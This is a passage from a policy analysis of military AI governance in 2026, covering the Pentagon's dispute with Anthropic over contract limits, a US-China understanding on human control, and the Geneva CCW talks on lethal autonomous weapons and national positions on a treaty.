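While these plans were taking shape, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances in its contract that the military would not use the models in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

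On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk and bar Pentagon contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The government normally uses the label to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge blocked the designation.

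Anthropic based its position partly on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet good enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. This is close to requiring a person to approve each attack, and is stricter than Directive 3000.09.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument that a company's terms of service are a strange place to decide how a democracy fights, and that a commander cannot plan around software that a supplier may switch off. The June memorandum made this policy. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

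The memorandum answers the worry about a sudden shutdown more convincingly than the worry about autonomous weapons. A contract could forbid a use without giving the supplier any means to interfere mid-mission. The administration did not want a company to set such a limit and punished Anthropic for asking for one, but nine months later it announced its own limit with China. If Bessent's broadest wording is accurate, the two limits are similar. But a court could enforce a limit in a company's contract, while the government set the limit with China itself and nobody can hold it to a remark on CNBC.

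### Why two governments could agree when 85 could not

The simplest explanation for the bilateral agreements is that they required little of the two countries. The Lima agreement confirmed what both already did, and the Shenzhen agreement has no text. But the A Coruña principles were not binding either, so this alone cannot explain why Washington and Beijing refused them.

It matters more who is making the promise in return. American planners care a great deal about how Chinese forces will use AI and very little about how most of the countries at A Coruña will. A promise from Beijing, if kept, changes the risks American forces face. At a large summit, the United States and China would have accepted limits that mainly affect countries with large arsenals, in return for promises from governments that have few such weapons. The American declaration of 2023 was weak in a different way, because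 it gathered many promises but none from China or Russia.

A written text also helps critics. Had the United States signed the 20 principles, journalists, campaigners and 35 other governments could have cited its signature when criticising its next drone programme. After a conversation between two leaders, only the other government can complain, and it has weapons programmes of its own that it would rather not discuss. Each government can describe the result to suit its own public. Bessent presented Shenzhen as a major achievement of the president's trip, while Xinhua described a Chinese leader urging caution. A larger group would have had to agree on the wording, which is also the main difficulty in the Geneva treaty talks.

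The two governments may have agreed on less than Bessent suggested. Only the Lima statement appears with the same content in both countries' official accounts. The September agreement created a channel and a meeting, and at Shenzhen the two leaders may have done no more than acknowledge a principle that each understood differently.

The American lead in technology explains little of this record. The United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint in 2024 but refused the text at A Coruña in 2026, when its share of the world's new computing power was larger. Its lead did not force the change, although Trump treated it as a reason not to slow down. The lead also did not bring China to endorse American principles. China made its clearest promise in Lima, on nuclear weapons, where American superiority in AI did not matter.

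The Shenzhen understanding would mean much more if either government wrote it into orders that its own forces must follow. The obvious place for the United States to do so is Directive 3000.09, which the White House wants reviewed every year. A sentence there stating which attacks need a person's approval, and at what stage, would show Beijing what Washington thinks it agreed to.

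## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen had no agreed text. In the same week, diplomats from 128 countries were in Geneva arguing about whether to start writing a text on autonomous weapons that would apply to every army. They finished before dawn on Saturday, 21 November 2026, and promised to produce a document by the end of 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

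### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its prohibitions are mostly in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other subjects. No protocol covers autonomous weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. International humanitarian law, the general law of war, does apply to them, and it requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

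The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. If each government had only an independent 1% chance of objecting, at least one would object nearly three times in four. In practice governments watch each other, and one that opposes a proposal can stay quiet while another takes the blame, so it is hard to tell from the public record who opposed it.

The rule has not always prevented agreement. In 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Their most recent protocol, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

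### Ten years of mandates

The parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. They held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. The main ones are that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can hold a machine to account. The principles are not binding, and neither Russia nor the United States disputes them.

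In 2021 the Convention's five-yearly review conference failed to go further. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked progress towards binding rules. President Biden's delegation preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would clarify what the law already required, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Human Rights Watch (2021) complained that the experts were given only ten days of meetings in 2022 and a vague task. American opposition to a treaty therefore predates the Trump administration's hostility to global governance.

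Two years later the parties agreed on a clearer task, to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026. Russia had first held up the meeting for more than a day by blocking its rules of procedure. This forced delegates to work informally and kept observers out of the main discussions, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty. Russia used much the same method in November 2026.

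### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Much of the argument is about whether machines can follow the law of war. Russia told the other parties in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does, and that it saw no need for new restrictions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worries about soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that machines cannot interpret such situations the way a person can. Both could be right about different weapons, since a missile that homes in on radars does not need to recognise a surrender.

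Most governments now favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. They agree much less about what to ban:

| Proposal | Weapons it would ban |
|---|---|
| ICRC | Those that target people directly, and those whose effects are unpredictable |
| Germany and France | Those completely outside human control |
| China | Those with all five features listed in its 2018 paper |

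The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons but restrict the kinds of target they attack, the area they cover and the time they stay active, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. ICRC (2026) adds that these weapons should attack only military objectives "by nature". A tank qualifies, but a farmhouse that soldiers have just occupied does not, because only its use makes it a military objective.

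China's definition is far narrower. The paper it gave the experts in 2018 described a lethal weapon that would operate without human involvement throughout its mission, could not be stopped once started, would kill regardless of conditions or targets, and would learn by itself to do more than its makers expected. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little by banning it. The ban China called for that year covered only the use of such weapons, so countries could still have developed them.

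Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for an hour and attack anyone carrying a rifle, but can recall it at any time. The ICRC would ban this drone because it targets people. Germany and France would probably regulate it, since a commander decides where and when it flies. China's definition would not cover it, because the commander can stop it. A government can therefore truthfully say it supports a ban while planning to build the weapons that worry campaigners most.

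### The text of September 2026

The experts completed their draft on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to a computer-generated United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can choose and attack targets on its own would therefore count even if its makers meant a person to approve each attack.

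The definition excludes weapons that attack only a particular group of targets people have selected, such as one enemy formation. It includes weapons that choose their own targets within a class, such as all tanks. Directive 3000.09 draws nearly the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The American delegation praised the definition. The text also pairs "control", the word most governments wanted, with "human judgment", the Pentagon's phrase.

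The United States also helped cut several passages from the draft. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, with cameras off and campaigners out of the room, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed requirements that the weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for people to review certain AI-identified targets before an attack. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* quotes one source who called the editing "death by a thousand small cuts".

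The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people, but other evidence supports much of its account. Human Rights Watch (2026) also named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on weaker wording. It found that the final version no longer mentioned design and development, or whether people could explain and trace what a system had done. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and Brazil regretted the loss of the words on reliability and predictability, though neither country named the United States (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

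The edit to "predictable" is easier to defend than some of the others, because the word is hard to define for any weapon in a battle and the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. But the Pentagon requires realistic testing of its own autonomous weapons and requires methods that its staff can audit, so it seems likely that American diplomats objected less to these practices than to letting other governments hold the United States to them.

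The experts still agreed that the law requires human control and judgment, and they kept restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with it. Even governments that disliked the cuts, such as Austria and Mexico, thought the text was good enough to start negotiations on.

### The conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November conference launch negotiations on a binding protocol that would ban some weapons and limit others. They wanted the parties to agree on it within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a report in The Guardian.

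The United States proposed a five-year path to non-binding guidelines. Its best argument, which its delegates made in September, was that the experts needed more time to work out how the law applies, when governments should review a modified weapon and what countries do in practice. They suggested that smaller legal and technical groups could perhaps do this work. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months. France tried to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

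Russia stopped the conference on its first morning, 16 November, by refusing to accept the agenda. It demanded that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end. No other country backed the demand, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Delegates spent much of the week in informal closed meetings. On Thursday Russia asked for several changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

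By Friday night a compromise seemed close. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which reproduces an AFP report, describes a draft that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would mostly have restated existing law, with room to develop new rules later. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations. Delegates crowded around the Russian representative during a break.

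The plan to negotiate a framework protocol failed overnight. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The Americans also said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control that week, but they would not commit to a binding treaty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was less inclined to blame Russia alone, saying that "nobody's innocent" and suggesting that other countries were behind the obstruction. Since one objection was enough to block the plan, Washington didn't need to use its own veto, and nobody can know whether it would have.

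### What "elaborate" means

The final mandate asks the parties to "elaborate", by consensus, an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The wording is easier to judge beside the two mandates before it, which GGE on LAWS (2022) and CCW (2025) quote:

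| Year | Task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate", by consensus, an instrument |

The verb "elaborate" matters less than campaigners feared. The parties had already used it in 2021, and a UN committee with a mandate to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a binding treaty in 2024. The three mandates differ in what the parties are to write, which has made real but slow progress from possible measures to elements of an instrument and then to the instrument itself.

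The word "instrument" is the weakness, because it can mean a treaty or a non-binding statement of intentions. The experts will recommend which it should be, and may recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open". The parties will still need consensus to choose a binding agreement. At the group's recent rate of ten days of formal meetings a year, the experts would have 20 days to write the text.

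Russia's tactics also led to procedural disputes that kept the conference from another of its tasks, checking how well countries follow the existing protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and lasers.

### Where governments stand

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the conference. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The number passed 70 in March 2026, after a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties, a majority. By November nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

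The countries with the most advanced weapons are mostly outside this group:

| Country | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding guidelines, over five years |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should decide how to exercise control |
| Israel | Against binding rules |
| Turkey | Against any step towards a binding instrument |
| India | More discussion, without "stigmatization" of the technology |
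| China | New rules if everyone agrees on them |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea | Continue within the Convention, with the major powers |
| Germany | Willing to negotiate a binding protocol, or to accept something weaker |
| France | A mixture of binding and non-binding rules |

Reports conflict most about America's allies. A report by the American broadcaster NPR, carried by WGCU, listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries demanding a strict timetable for binding rules. The Guardian listed both among the countries opposing a new binding law, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France and Germany's own statements fall in between. In September the French delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work towards whatever could win consensus. The German foreign ministry said much the same in November, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen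 über Killer-Roboter*. NPR and the Guardian each seem to have reported only part of a deliberately flexible position.

Reports also describe China's position differently. The Guardian listed it with Ukraine and Iran among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* noted that China had abstained in the General Assembly a month earlier, and quoted a French researcher who saw a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The two accounts are compatible if China would accept a protocol that used its own definition of autonomous weapons.

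### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has no consensus rule, so its votes show more clearly what governments want. Its First Committee, which includes every UN member, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. The full Assembly votes later, and its totals differ slightly. The counts of committee votes in favour for the first three years come from the campaign coalition's records, including Stop Killer Robots' record of the 2024 vote.

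| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Consultations open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | A finished draft, for future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Negotiations |

In 2026 the United States voted with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Since 2024, President Trump had returned to office and the resolutions had become more demanding. The 2025 text, UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, called on the parties to the Convention to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The Biden administration had also opposed a binding treaty, so it might have abstained on that text or voted against it. But most American allies voted in favour, whatever their doubts about a treaty, so the change of president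 probably explains most of the change in the American vote.

The votes had little effect on American policy, but they give other governments an alternative to the Convention. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which covered human rights and security threats as well as the law of war, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*.

### Weapons makers outside the United States

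Much of the technology for autonomous weapons comes from outside the United States. Since the 1990s Israel has made the Harpy, a drone that circles an area and dives on enemy radars without an operator choosing the target. UN experts monitoring the war in Libya reported in 2021 that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had hunted retreating fighters there and could attack without a link to its operator. Its maker replied that an operator selects the target. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese companies of selling drones they advertised as fully autonomous.

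The war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards autonomy, because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for targets and choose among them by itself. It ran on a small Nvidia computer mounted on a Chinese-made board. Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of machines instead of piloting each one, according to RBC-Ukraine, although manufacturers there expect people to keep making the decision to strike.

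It is uncertain how often a machine has chosen a human target in combat. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already a reality. But Burkhalter's *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (2026) reports that in August neither the UN nor the ICRC could confirm that anyone had used one against people. Outsiders usually have to rely on claims by the maker or the enemy, and both have reasons to exaggerate.

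The American lead in frontier models and data centres gives Washington little control over autonomous weapons. A drone needs a camera, an explosive and a modest chip of a kind widely sold for robots and machines. American export controls on AI chips target far larger computers. If the United States stopped building autonomous weapons, Russia and Ukraine would still have the same reasons to build them.

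### Landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners who have lost hope of consensus usually point to two treaties negotiated outside the Convention. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban, and 122 countries signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Its talks began in February 2007 and produced a treaty in May 2008, after the 15 months Docherty mentioned. Human Rights Watch proposed the same approach for autonomous weapons after the failed conference of 2021.

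The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. In September, Singapore told the preparatory meeting that a binding agreement would hardly be effective without the countries that have the most capable weapons.

The record only partly supports Singapore, because a treaty can make a weapon embarrassing or unprofitable even for countries that stay out. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, WGCU notes. Many other countries destroyed their mines, and the legal trade nearly ended. The last American maker of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them.

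These effects were weakest in a major war. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States sent them to Ukraine in 2023. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty, a decision Al-Monitor (2026) attributes to Russian threats.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than landmines or cluster munitions. Armies had other ways to do most of what those weapons did, while autonomy is becoming more useful each year. Inspectors can recognise a landmine, but they may be unable to tell an autonomous drone from a remotely controlled one if only the software differs. A treaty would work best if it covered things that members control themselves, such as exports, components and the purchases of their own armed forces.

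Supporters of a treaty also disagree about whether to leave Geneva. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. Brazil prefers the Convention but says it cannot wait indefinitely. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) found that new processes were gaining support while the Convention remained the main forum.

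Governments could also use the General Assembly, as they did for the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty in March 2013. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons won 163 votes in October, so they could probably do the same if the experts' work fails in 2028.

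### If American influence were weaker

A weaker United States would change very little within the Convention. It would keep its veto, which comes with membership, and so would Russia, Israel and Turkey. Russia did most of the blocking in November, though it has far less AI technology than the United States. Without the American delegation, a few more clauses might have survived in September, but Russia could have removed the same ones by refusing to agree.

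Weaker American influence could make allies either more or less willing to restrict autonomous weapons. Britain, Japan and South Korea might find it easier to sign a treaty that Washington disliked, especially if they no longer expected to fight beside American forces. But these governments also have weapons industries and security worries. One that trusted American protection less would probably want more weapons that need few soldiers, just as the countries near Russia wanted landmines again. Fear of an attack is usually a stronger motive than freedom from American pressure, so these allies would more likely restrict the weapons less.

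The United States also influences other countries by example. The Pentagon publishes its rules on autonomous weapons, and 58 states had endorsed similar principles by late 2024. A weaker United States would spread those rules less, and an army that buys Chinese or Turkish drones may never have to consider them. The value of the example depends on American policy, however, and the White House has ordered the Pentagon to revise its rules.

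A change in that policy could have more effect than a change in American strength. If the United States backed a binding treaty, Russia could still block it in Geneva. But a treaty negotiated elsewhere that included the United States and most of its allies would cover a large share of the world's arms production, which the landmine treaty never did. No American administration has supported a binding treaty.
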